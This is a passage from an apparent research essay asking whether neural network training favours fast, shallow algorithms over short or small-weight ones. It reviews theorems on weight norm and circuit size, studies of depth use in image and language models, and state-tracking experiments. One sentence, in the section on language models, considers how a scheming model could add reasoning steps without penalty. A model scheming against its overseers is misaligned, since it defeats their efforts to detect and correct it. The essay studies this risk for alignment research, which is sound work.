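and not with the plain number of gates. For a given number of gates, this expression is smaller if they sit in a few wide levels. Counting an XOR as one gate, the parity tree, with levels of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, comes to about 129. A chain of 63 XOR gates, one per level, comes to about 500. By this reckoning the tree is almost four times cheaper than the chain, although both do the same total work.

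This would be a reason for networks to learn shallow solutions if deep circuits really needed a larger R. But the expression is only an upper bound on the R that a deep circuit needs, and a better construction might achieve a smaller value. Jacot thinks the exponent 2/3 is probably an artefact of the proof or of the way he defined R. The definition does combine the contributions of different layers by the same 2/3 rule, while R_lin adds them up.

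The choice of norm can even reverse a bias toward low depth. Suppose a residual network has to add 1 to some value, and each layer can add an offset directly. If one layer does this alone, its offset contributes 1 to both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. If 20 layers add 0.05 each, the L1 norm is still 1, but the squared L2 norm falls to 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. The 2/3 rule instead raises the total from 1 to about 4.5. Ordinary weight decay uses L2, so in this case it would favour spreading the change over all 20 layers.

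Jacot's circuit-size result supports the idea that small weights can go with little total computation in an untied network, provided that the norm weights each parameter by its influence. The theorem is therefore not about weight decay as people usually apply it. Jacot points out that in deep fully connected networks, the L2 norm of the parameters is instead roughly related to a kind of rank, which reflects how many independent directions of variation the function needs.

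In the untied case, as with Hubinger's circuit priors, a preference for fewer gates is also a preference for shorter descriptions. But a program that repeats itself can have a short description and still need a large circuit. Jacot says that minimising circuit size works badly compared with finding the shortest program on tasks where the running time is much longer than the description. A program that applies a simple rule a million times might take a few hundred bits to describe, but a circuit that follows it step by step has to contain a million copies of the rule.

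### Looped networks: the norm as the length of a program

A looped network needs to store the rule only once. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, worked out what this does to the smallest possible norm. His networks apply one transformer block over and over until a halting unit stops them. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ and lies below a fixed maximum. The context, which is the row of positions the block works on, grows by one position per step, so the network never runs out of memory. For any function f that some program computes on every input, he proved that

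min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

The minimum covers all networks of this type that compute f, whatever their width. The expression ‖θ‖_p^p is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, so p = 1 gives the L1 norm and p = 2 gives the squared L2 norm. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

No non-zero weight is smaller than δ, so the left-hand side is at least the number of non-zero weights, N. To get a lower bound on the norm, Musat turns the network into a program. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing and can be removed, which leaves at most roughly N units and weight matrices no larger than about N by N. Recording each remaining weight's position takes about log2 N bits, and recording its value takes only a few more because the precision is fixed. This list, together with a fixed program that can simulate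 any network of this type, is a program for f. If the weights are as small as possible, its length is about N log2 N bits. K(f) can't be greater than that, so N must be at least about K(f)/log2 K(f).

For the upper bound, Musat turns the shortest program into a network. A weight with fixed precision can hold only a few bits in its value, but its position in the matrix can hold more. The choice of positions for 1,000 non-zero entries in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix encodes about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 bits per weight. Musat stores the program in these positions and adds a small reader circuit with a row counter and a column counter. On each pass through the loop, the circuit reads one matrix entry, advances the counters and writes a 0 or a 1 into the context. When the whole matrix is in the context, a fixed set of weights, the interpreter, decodes and runs the program. As the program gets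 longer, the share of the norm that comes from the reader and the interpreter approaches zero.

These networks can be extremely slow. For a program of a million bits, Musat's recipe gives a matrix with about 2,500 rows and columns, and the network makes about six million passes to read the program before running its first step. The program may then run for any finite time. These passes don't add to the norm, however many there are. The bound depends on K(f), which ignores running time, so in a looped network, preferring the smallest norm would mean preferring short programs, however slow they are.

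The recipe is also far from the limit even when the shortest program is a million bits long. K(f)/log2 K(f) is then about 50,000, but the recipe uses about 375,000 non-zero entries to store the program. A more compact pattern in the same matrix would still need about 146,000, nearly three times the limiting value. For a function as simple as parity, the fixed interpreter would probably account for most of the norm, and a network that implements the loop directly would have a much smaller norm. The theorem is little help in determining which of two short algorithms has the smaller norm.

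K(f) also doesn't settle by itself which functions count as simple, because it depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K(f) by at most a constant that is the same for every f. The constant becomes negligible in Musat's limit, but it can decide the ranking of functions whose programs are short. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. In a looped network, the architecture determines which operations have short descriptions.

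### Where speed and simplicity part

Tying the weights thus separates a preference for little computation from a preference for short programs. In an untied network, each further step needs more weights, so a slow algorithm usually has a large norm. A looped network reuses the same weights at each step, so further steps need no weights beyond those that decide when to stop. Evidence that a weight penalty makes an untied network learn a fast algorithm is therefore no reason to expect the same from a looped one.

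This holds for the plain norm, which weight decay penalizes, but Jacot's weighting by influence could give a different answer. In a looped network, changing one weight affects the output through every repetition of the block. If the 64 effects in the invented example all pushed the output in the same direction, R_lin would count each weight 64 times, as it would in the untied network. If some effects cancelled out, the count would be lower. So a bias against parameters that strongly affect the output might penalize repetition even when the weights are tied. However, Jacot proves nothing about looped networks, and his theorem doesn't establish that training has such a bias.

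In a language model, each layer usually has its own weights, but the model reuses all of them for every token it writes. Musat treats writing out intermediate tokens as another form of looping, and he expects his theorem to hold for most looped architectures with fixed precision and unlimited memory. A preference for small weights could then discourage a model from doing a lot of separate work within one pass, but not from writing a thousand tokens where ten would do. If a schemer could write out its extra reasoning using skills it already has, taking more steps would not increase the weight norm.

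Real looped networks also have limited time and memory, and Musat leaves these limits for future work. As in Bushnaq's sketch, a cap on the number of repetitions would exclude the slowest programs but would not favour the faster ones among the rest.

### Smallest possible weights and the weights that training finds

Both main theorems concern the smallest norm that any network could achieve, and neither shows that gradient descent finds it. Finding it would be remarkable for circuits, because no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit is significantly better than trying all of them. For looped networks, finding it is impossible in general, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every function.

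Jacot hopes to prove something weaker, that training finds a reasonably small circuit when the task breaks down into simple parts. He is hopeful because the difficulty of a sum stays within a constant of the total difficulty of its terms. This makes the problem approximately convex over functions, and convex problems have no bad local minima where a search could get stuck. But gradient descent changes parameters, and the problem isn't convex in the parameters. The measure R also isn't practical to differentiate, so one can't simply add it to a loss function. R_lin is differentiable, but the two-sided bound doesn't cover it. Jacot describes his early results on training as promising and leaves the proof for later work.

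Musat connects his minimum to the usual training objective. Suppose training finds the global minimum of the number of bits needed to correct the model's errors plus a multiple of the norm. With the right multiplier, the solution describes the data almost as briefly as the best solution under a prior that gives each function f the weight 2^(−K(f)), and the relative difference vanishes as the task gets more complex. The right multiplier grows with the logarithm of the length of the shortest total description. Nobody knows that length in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. In many training runs, people choose the weight decay for other reasons.

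Musat doubts that looped networks with small random weights already follow the Solomonoff prior, which favours functions with short programs. If they did, training might not need to reach the minimum. He considers increasingly large networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change with network size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, the non-zero weights are so sparse that almost every network produces no output. Either way, the distribution doesn't put a substantial share of its probability on small networks that work, as a prior over programs must. He leaves open whether large random networks that do produce output might favour short programs in some other way.

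One also cannot turn the minimum norm directly into a prior by giving each function a weight that shrinks exponentially with its norm, because the weights add up to infinity. About N log2 N bits are enough to describe a function whose minimum norm is N in units of δ^p, so the number of such functions grows roughly like N^N, which is faster than any exponential penalty β^(−N) shrinks. For networks without loops, Musat notes that earlier work by Mingard and colleagues found a closer match between random weights and a preference for simple functions.

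## Do networks that leave layers unused show a bias toward speed?

Quintin Pope, later Belrose's co-author, claimed in a 2022 comment that SGD already gives deep networks a bias toward minimal depth. He cited three papers, which he read as showing that a network with more layers than its task requires makes little use of the extra ones, that long chains of layers lose the ability to represent high-rank functions, and that some image classifiers make their decisions through paths much shorter than the whole network. He suggested that researchers could tune a network's speed bias by intervening on whatever causes this bias toward minimal depth.

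A network runs every layer whether or not the solution needs it, so Pope's claim has to be that training favours solutions that need little serial depth. Evidence for this would have to show that training favoured such solutions over equally good ones because they needed less depth.

### Networks that sort their inputs early

In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained image classifiers of various depths and measured how early in each network the classes could be told apart. At each layer, they averaged the activations of each class's training images and assigned every image to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a chosen share ε of the training images. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the total number of layers.

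They trained convolutional networks with 400 channels (sets of image filters) per layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the rule classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly from the eighth layer on, and adding layers hardly changed where this began. Effective depth was also nearly constant for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

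Of the three papers, this one comes closest to Pope's claim. But effective depth measures where in the network the answer becomes readable, not how many serial steps the answer needs. A twenty-layer residual network could compute the parity tree in its first six layers or in its last six. Both solutions take six steps, but the first has an effective depth of 6 and the second has an effective depth of 20. A preference for low serial depth would not favour either, so it can't by itself explain why trained networks sort their inputs early.

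The loss function may explain why networks separate the classes early. Cross-entropy, which Galanti and colleagues used, keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident, even after it gets every training image right. A network that separates the classes by layer 8 can use the remaining layers to push them further apart, and the classes did form tighter clusters in the deeper networks. This is a conjecture, but if separating the classes early lowers the loss in this way, networks that do so fit the training data better, which would explain the result without a preference for speed.

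Galanti and colleagues write that the depth SGD reaches is "not necessarily the lowest" at which the classes could be separated. Calculating the lowest depth is computationally hard, so they estimate it by training shallower networks, but this shows only which solutions SGD can find.

They also used weight decay (coefficient 0.0005) in all of these runs, and their hypothesis is explicitly about SGD with weight decay. A preference for small weights could therefore be involved, though it is not obvious how. Batch normalization follows each hidden layer and rescales every channel's output to a standard spread. Halving all of a hidden layer's weights therefore leaves the function unchanged, so a small norm doesn't directly indicate a simple function in these networks.

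Effective depth rose when Galanti and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. In a ten-layer MNIST network with 50 channels per layer, it rose from 5 to 10 when 2% of the labels were random, with the threshold ε at 0.01. In a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with 400 channels per layer, it rose only from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% were random, with ε at 0.02. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, which takes a longer description, so a preference for short descriptions predicts that such solutions will appear only when shorter ones can't fit the data. Capacity also matters, since, as Galanti and colleagues point out, a network of fixed width can't fit ever more random labels without more layers. The data sets and thresholds differ, but the smaller increase in the wider network is what one would expect if later layers memorize the labels that earlier layers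 lack the capacity to memorize.

### Low rank

The rank of a linear function is the number of independent directions in its output. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, used a continuous version, the effective rank:

ρ = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of the function's total stretching that occurs in direction i. If the function stretches 64 directions equally, ρ is ln 64, or about 4.2. If it keeps only one direction, ρ is 0. For non-linear networks, they applied the same formula to a table of similarities between the last-layer activations for different inputs.

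In 4,096 random draws of weights for networks with 32 units per layer and between 1 and 16 layers, deeper networks tended to have lower effective rank. After training, networks of different depths all reached zero training error on the same task, but the deeper ones had learned solutions of lower rank. In linear networks, this pattern also appeared with several other optimizers, including random search, which uses no gradients.

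Rank measures neither speed nor description length. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has the highest possible effective rank, yet it needs no computation and takes one line to describe. Parity outputs a single number, so the loop, the tree and the two-level formula can all end in a layer of rank one, and a bias toward low rank wouldn't favour any of them over the others. Huh and colleagues explicitly limit their simplicity claim to the last-layer activations and don't extend it to the function.

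Pope recognised that rank is a different notion and illustrated this with the identity function. He argued that each further matrix multiplication in a chain tends to reduce the rank, so a high-rank function needs a short route. This might favour shallow circuits for high-rank functions, but a ten-class classifier doesn't need high rank at its output. The plain networks that Huh and colleagues studied also have no short route, because every input passes through every matrix. Their experiments compare deep networks with shallow ones, whereas a speed bias concerns deep and shallow solutions within the same network.

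In one of their experiments, deep networks even failed to fit the training data. They trained ReLU networks of increasing depth on linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks reached zero training loss, but the loss got worse as the depth and the rank increased. They tried a wide range of training settings and concede that an optimizer they don't know of might succeed. An inductive bias affects which solution a network learns among those that fit, and here the deep networks didn't find one that fit.

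Weight decay can also produce low rank. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, starts from a known formula for linear networks with L layers. The smallest squared norm that implements a matrix A is

min ‖θ‖² = L · Σ s_i^(2/L)

where s_i is the factor by which A stretches direction i. The cheapest way to stretch a direction by s is to stretch it by s^(1/L) in every layer, which adds s^(2/L) to the squared norm each time. With 30 layers, a stretch by 2 costs about 31 and a stretch by 0.01 costs about 22, although the first is 200 times as large. So in a deep network the norm mostly counts how many directions the function keeps, and is roughly L times the rank.

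Jacot extends this to deep ReLU networks and proves that, when the norm is close to its minimum, almost all the weight matrices have k singular values (stretching factors) near 1 and the rest near 0, where k is a generalised rank of the function. Most layers therefore pass on the same k dimensions. When he trained networks of up to about 30 layers on data with an ideal rank of 2, adding depth lengthened this middle stretch of layers and left the rest of the structure essentially unchanged. Greater depth also reduced the rank from 3 to 1, and beyond 25 layers training failed and the weights shrank to zero. A weight penalty can thus produce a network whose surplus layers do almost nothing, without any preference for speed. But the penalty can't explain the low rank that Huh and colleagues found in random, untrained networks.

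### Short paths through residual networks

Pope's remaining paper concerns image classifiers built as residual networks. Each module only adds its result to the running state, so a signal can go through the module or skip it, and n modules give 2^n paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, on CIFAR-10. They deleted one module at a time without retraining. No deletion noticeably changed accuracy, except for those of a few modules that shrink the image. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

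The network still uses its expendable modules. Any one of them contributes little, but deleting ten at random raised the error rate from about 6% to about 20%.

Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient travels along paths of each length. A typical path goes through 27 modules. But the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of modules it passes through, so nearly all of it comes through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check that the longer paths weren't needed, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, which made a typical path 11 or 12 modules long. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

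This mechanism is a form of ease of discovery. The gradient is strong along short paths and very faint along long ones, so gradient descent mostly adjusts what the short paths do, even if a solution on the long paths would be better. The skip connections also matter, because without them there would be no short paths. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, a follow-up from the same year, argues that the effective mix of paths changes during training, mainly through the scaling factors in batch normalization, and that this makes very deep networks easy to train without giving up the advantage of depth.

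CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to need much depth. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes networks that run several residual functions side by side in each module. With 1.7 million parameters, a 14-layer network of this kind had an error rate of 6.42%, while two versions of the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters had 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer multi-residual network was somewhat worse, at 7.37%. So classifiers with very different serial depths can do about equally well on this task. But the experimenters chose the depths, so the comparison doesn't show which solution training would tend to produce if both were available in one network.

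### Do language models use their depth?

Open language models can also lose many layers and keep working on some tests, but not on others. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the last layer always has to stay, but that the other deep layers are not critical for storing knowledge. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) summarises the result as showing that half the layers could be removed without much effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that the same was not true of mathematics. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) documents a similar gap on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning, even when training after the removal repairs some of the damage.

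To find out what deeper layers do, Csordás and colleagues ran school mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on later tokens. But these layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. They conclude that the second half of the model refines the probabilities of the next token and doesn't compute intermediate results for other layers to build on.

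That might be a wasteful way to answer a maths question, but the training loss rewards it because the loss measures how accurate those probabilities are. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from how loss falls with depth. Most layers seem to do similar jobs, and their errors partly cancel, as in an average of many estimates. If the squared error of such an average falls as 1/n, removing one of 40 equally useful layers raises it by only 2.6%. A model that uses dozens of layers for gains this small shows little sign of trying to limit its depth.

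If training penalised average depth, models should also use fewer layers on easy problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such effect on mathematics problems of varying difficulty or on questions requiring different numbers of reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on tasks ranging from everyday language to competition mathematics. The share of layers in effective use changed little with model size or task difficulty. It was also no higher in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, so these models probably get their extra computation from writing more tokens.

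Hu and colleagues use "effective depth" in a different sense from Galanti and colleagues, and they measure it in several ways that disagree. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, one measure is the layer at which the model switches from erasing features to strengthening them, which is layer 46. Another is the layer at which the intermediate prediction begins to share enough top candidates with the final one, which is layer 59. Depending on the measure, either more than a quarter of the layers or fewer than a tenth lie beyond the effective depth. They warn that the measures are somewhat unstable, and in one model the estimate dropped to layer 1 on a single task.

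The finding that depth use is fixed may not hold everywhere. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tests five model families on a relational reasoning task and reports that some of the larger models need fewer layers for easier cases. This doesn't require a speed bias, because a network with no preference about depth can also reach an answer sooner when a case takes fewer steps. Nor would a penalty on the maximum depth predict that easier cases need fewer layers.

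### A preference, or layers that training fails to use?

Most current language models use a design called pre-layer normalization, in which each layer takes a rescaled copy of the running state as input but adds its output to the original, so the state grows. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the state has length 10 after 100 layers, and the next layer can change it by only about a tenth of its length. To have as much influence as the first layer did, that layer would have to produce an output ten times as long. If it did this by scaling up its output weights, their squared norm would be a hundred times as large. Csordás and colleagues note that training could in principle make this adjustment but that weight decay discourages it. They don't report a comparison without weight decay, so how much it contributes is unknown.

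Other researchers call the problem the "curse of depth", a term from work by Sun and colleagues that *IMU-1* (2026) summarises. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reproduces it in controlled experiments, in which deeper models had greater variance in their last layer and used their layers less effectively. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that useful computation is concentrated in a subset of layers in the same way across 26 protein models, including some that don't generate their output from left to right, so the cause isn't specific to predicting text.

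The clearest sign of an optimization failure comes from very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard pre-layer-normalization transformers stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. A 512-layer residual network can match a 256-layer one exactly if its extra layers add nothing to the residual stream, so training failed to reach a solution at least as good as the 256-layer one. A speed bias only chooses among solutions that fit equally well, so it can't explain why the deeper network fit worse. With a modified residual stream, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, so more depth could still help on this task. The 512-layer results come from a single run per method.

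At ordinary depths, changes to the training procedure can bring later layers into use. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models that start training with few layers and gain more along the way use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start. The remedy that Sun and colleagues proposed, which divides the normalized input to layer l by √l, did not have this effect in the same study and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. So the growth of the running state probably doesn't fully explain why later layers go unused, and neither does a fixed preference for shallow solutions if the order in which layers are added changes how much the model uses them.

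The training data also matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics problems from scratch, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, unlike in most of their tests on large pretrained models. The effect was stronger when the models didn't have to predict the text of the question, which is much less predictable than the answer. It was strongest in MoEUT, a transformer that shares weights across layers. Sharing lets a network compute later steps without adding to its weight norm, so this result fits a weight-norm explanation. Csordás and colleagues instead point out that sharing lets later layers reuse what earlier ones have learned, which would make ease of discovery the explanation.

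Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a model uses its depth. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines two looped language models in which the distinct iterations contributed almost nothing. Weight norm probably doesn't explain this. But both models had far less training than is now usual, and the paper suggests that useful iterations might emerge with more.

Pope was right that researchers can influence how much depth a network uses. They can apparently do so by changing normalization, training schedules or weight sharing. But these methods change which layers gradient descent can easily use, and they could work even if training had no bias toward less computation.

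### Which explanations remain

A speed bias remains a serious explanation only for the results of Galanti and colleagues, because their deeper networks fit the training data almost perfectly and still sorted the inputs at about the same layer. Simplicity, weight norm or ease of discovery could also explain those results.

| Finding | Explanations left standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classes become separable at a nearly constant layer | All four | The networks fit almost equally well, but every run used weight decay and nobody knows the shallowest possible solution |
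| Random labels raise the effective depth | All four, along with limited width | Memorizing takes a longer description, more weights and, in a narrow network, more layers |
| Deeper networks learn solutions of lower rank | Small weights and ease of discovery | Weight decay penalizes rank, and training already starts from low rank; rank itself measures neither speed nor description length |
| Residual image classifiers rely on short paths | Ease of discovery | The gradient fades exponentially along long paths |
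| Later layers of language models have little effect on other layers | Small weights and ease of discovery | Later layers need larger weights to have the same influence, and other training methods increase their use |
| Very deep transformers get worse with more layers | Ease of discovery | Training misses a better solution that the network could represent |

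## When a task has both a fast and a slow algorithm, which one does training find?

Nobody knows the shallowest possible solution to image classification, so researchers can't compare a trained network with it. State-tracking tasks avoid this problem because their main algorithms are known, and researchers can often tell which one a trained network has learned.

State tracking means following a hidden state through a sequence of updates:

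q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t updates, σ_t is the latest update and δ is a fixed rule. For example, someone shuffles five cups a hundred times and announces each shuffle, and the task is to give the order of the cups after each one. Parity, whose state is a single bit, is the smallest task of this kind.

### Step by step, or by scan

The obvious algorithm applies the shuffles one at a time, so its serial depth is about the length of the sequence. The faster algorithm combines two consecutive shuffles into a single equivalent shuffle, which can be computed without knowing where the cups were before. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking in these terms, with a finite set of updates, an operation that combines any two of them into one, and a neutral update that changes nothing. The grouping doesn't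 affect the result, so a tree like the one for parity can combine 100 shuffles in seven levels.

The tree gives only the final order. To get the order after every shuffle without adding depth, a network needs a scan. At level l of a scan, each position combines its own result with the one 2^(l−1) places earlier. The results cover two shuffles, then four, then eight, until each position's result covers every shuffle up to that point.

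| 100 shuffles | Serial depth | Combinations of two shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, every order | 99 | 99 |
| Tree, final order only | 7 | 99 |
| Scan, every order | 7 | 573 |

The scan has a fourteenth of the depth but does almost six times as much work, because the step-by-step algorithm produces every intermediate order along the way. In many state-tracking experiments, the network must output every intermediate state. On those tasks, a bias toward low serial depth would favour the scan, while a bias toward low total work would favour the step-by-step algorithm.

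### Transformers with no room for the slow algorithm

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, called a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence's length. They proved that transformers can track any finite set of states with logarithmic depth. The depth needn't grow at all for many tasks, including shuffles of three or four objects. It probably must grow for shuffles of five, because otherwise a widely held conjecture about circuits would be false.

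They then trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 tasks with sequences of 100 updates. On every task, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. Even 16 layers are too few to do 100 updates one after another. In principle, each layer could handle several updates at once by looking up the result in a table, but 16 layers would have to handle about seven updates each. If every update can be any of the 120 shuffles of five objects, such a table has 120^7 rows, or about 360 trillion. So the experiment showed that gradient descent can find shallow solutions, which was surprising, but not that it prefers them, because the networks were too shallow for the step-by-step solution.

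Liu and colleagues didn't try to identify the learned algorithms in full. On one task, in which a walker moves along a line with a wall at each end, they found attention heads that locate the nearest wall, as in their theoretical construction. On parity, accuracy fell on strings whose count of ones had been rare in training, which suggests that the networks counted the ones and looked up whether the count was odd.

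The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training, whereas LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time, remained perfectly accurate. Transformers that learned to output the state after each update and to attend mainly to recent positions were perfectly accurate on longer strings too. Their training data contained the intermediate steps, which largely determined the algorithm they learned.

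More is known about the algorithms that language models learn. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, of either three or five objects, and used 90% of them for training. Most of their experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, to give the state after every shuffle. They looked for the algorithm in two main ways:

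- They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the state from the activations of one layer. If the network goes step by step, the share of positions whose state is readable should grow by the same amount with each layer. In a scan it should double.
- They changed the first shuffle of a sequence and then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer, to see whether the original answer came back. In a scan, the stretch that they must restore grows exponentially with depth.

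Both methods suggested that the models used a scan. Some models used a plain scan. Others first worked out whether the overall permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, then used a scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step algorithm. The models were nearly perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply, generally later for models that used the plain scan.

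Twelve layers are again too few to carry out 100 steps one at a time. They are enough for the first twelve positions, but the models used a scan there too. This is weak evidence that training prefers a scan, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and the later positions require one. To go step by step at the first twelve, the network would have had to learn a second algorithm that it didn't need.

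The results on three objects count against a bias toward low serial depth. A network can solve this task at a depth that doesn't grow with sequence length by tracking whether the permutation is odd or even and counting rotations modulo 3. On long sequences this solution is shallower than a scan, and the models could in theory have represented it, but Li and colleagues found no model that used it throughout. The models that began with the odd-or-even step used only half of this solution. They also learned more slowly and generalized less well, so gradient descent may have trouble learning it.

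Which version of the scan a model learned depended on its architecture, its starting weights and the order of the training data. Models first trained to predict only whether the permutation was odd or even later used the version that starts by computing this. Models first trained to predict text generated from a simple topic model always learned the plain scan. The final task was the same, so these results fit ease of discovery better than a fixed preference for some property of the finished solution.

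### Networks built for one algorithm

In other work on how networks learn to compose group elements, the architecture decides the algorithm. (A group is a set of reversible updates, such as the shuffles of five cups.) Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that receive k elements and give only their product. A network with one hidden layer has to combine all k at once. For a cyclic group, which works like the hours on a clock, their construction needs a width of

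(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊|G|/2⌋

where |G| is the number of elements. With ten elements, this is 5,760 units for sequences of 8 and about 2.8 million for sequences of 16. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width at which networks learned the task almost perfectly roughly followed this formula.

Depth removes the exponential growth, as Marchetti and colleagues showed by constructing two networks. A recurrent network composes the elements one at a time in k steps, and a feedforward network composes them in a tree of log2 k layers. Both perform k − 1 compositions, so the two algorithms do the same total work but differ in serial depth. But each architecture allows only one of them, because the recurrent network receives a single element per step and the feedforward network has too few layers to go step by step. Marchetti and colleagues also set these weights by hand. They found structure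 in trained recurrent networks that partly matches their construction, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches either solution.

Their results on training are about ease of discovery and concern the networks with one hidden layer. Starting from very small weights, these networks learn the group one component at a time, beginning with the components that the input encoding makes most prominent and, other things being equal, with those of the lowest dimension. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats the composition of just two elements, so there are no steps to do in sequence.

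### What sharing weights changes

Because extra steps need extra weights only in an untied network, looping should shift networks toward the slow algorithm if small weights or short descriptions matter to training. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped and untied transformers that do the same amount of computation, and at first sight looping changes little:

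| Task | Looped | Untied, same computation | One layer, used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 99.6% (1 layer × 12) | 100% (12 layers) | 0% |
| Following 32 hops through 256 letters | 99.5% (1 layer × 6) | 99.6% (6 layers) | 49.0% |
| Symbolic school mathematics | 73.2% (1 layer × 8) | 73.2% (8 layers) | 24.5% |

In the second task, accuracy rules out the slow algorithm, though it doesn't identify the one the networks learned. Each hop goes back to an earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves on to the letter after it. Six layers can't make 32 hops one at a time, so both networks must have found a faster algorithm. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contains a construction for k hops with ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers, which is seven for 32 hops. So a looped network can learn a fast algorithm when it isn't deep enough to run a slow one.

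Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models of up to a billion parameters. The looped models predicted text less well than untied models that used the same amount of computation, but scored nearly as well on reasoning tests, and sometimes better. Saunshi and colleagues call this an inductive bias toward reasoning. But the looped models fit the training data less well, so training wasn't choosing between equally good solutions.

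Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave networks more time. The prompt listed the links of a 16-node ring in random order, and the network had to name the node H links after a given start, for H up to 15. One network looped a block of four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers and eight times the parameters. A run counted as a success if the network was at least 80% accurate for every H.

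With a learning rate of 0.001, the looped network succeeded in all five runs and the untied one in none. At 0.0003, the untied network succeeded in four of five, so it could represent a solution, but training didn't find one at the higher rate. The looped networks also had specially chosen starting weights and a signal indicating the current pass, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of weight sharing.

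Probes showed that the two kinds of network found their answers differently. In the looped network, the intermediate nodes became readable one after another, roughly one hop per pass. When Sesodia and colleagues swapped in the activations from a prompt with another starting node, the network finished the walk from that node instead, so it was using these intermediate results. In the successful untied networks, almost nothing was readable until layer 25, and then on four-hop questions all four nodes appeared within a few layers. It isn't clear what algorithm the untied networks use, because the probes read only the position just before the answer, and earlier layers may prepare the result at other positions.

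The looped networks made fewer hops per pass when they had more passes. With four passes, they made several hops in each. With 16 passes of a two-layer block, two of the three runs examined made about one hop per pass and finished an eight-hop walk by pass 12. The 16-pass network also made all twelve hops forward on a ring of 16 nodes, even though four hops back lead to the same node. A bias toward low serial depth should favour the shorter route, but a bias toward short descriptions might not, because the network would need a second procedure for going back and a rule for choosing the direction.

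Other evidence that loops carry out steps is thin. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a looped transformer that computes parity by cycling through four distinct states, one per pass, on alternating inputs. In a pilot experiment in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a looped transformer got about one more position right with each pass, but this was a single run that never reached its accuracy target.

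Looped language models are harder to interpret, because the same model can resemble an ordinary deep network or a repeated program depending on the measure. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies one whose passes add up to 192 layers. It finds that a layer's average effect on the final output depends on when the layer runs and shows no trace of the weight sharing. But when effects are measured relative to nearby targets within the loop, the same ones repeat in every pass.

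### Loops that use up the time they have

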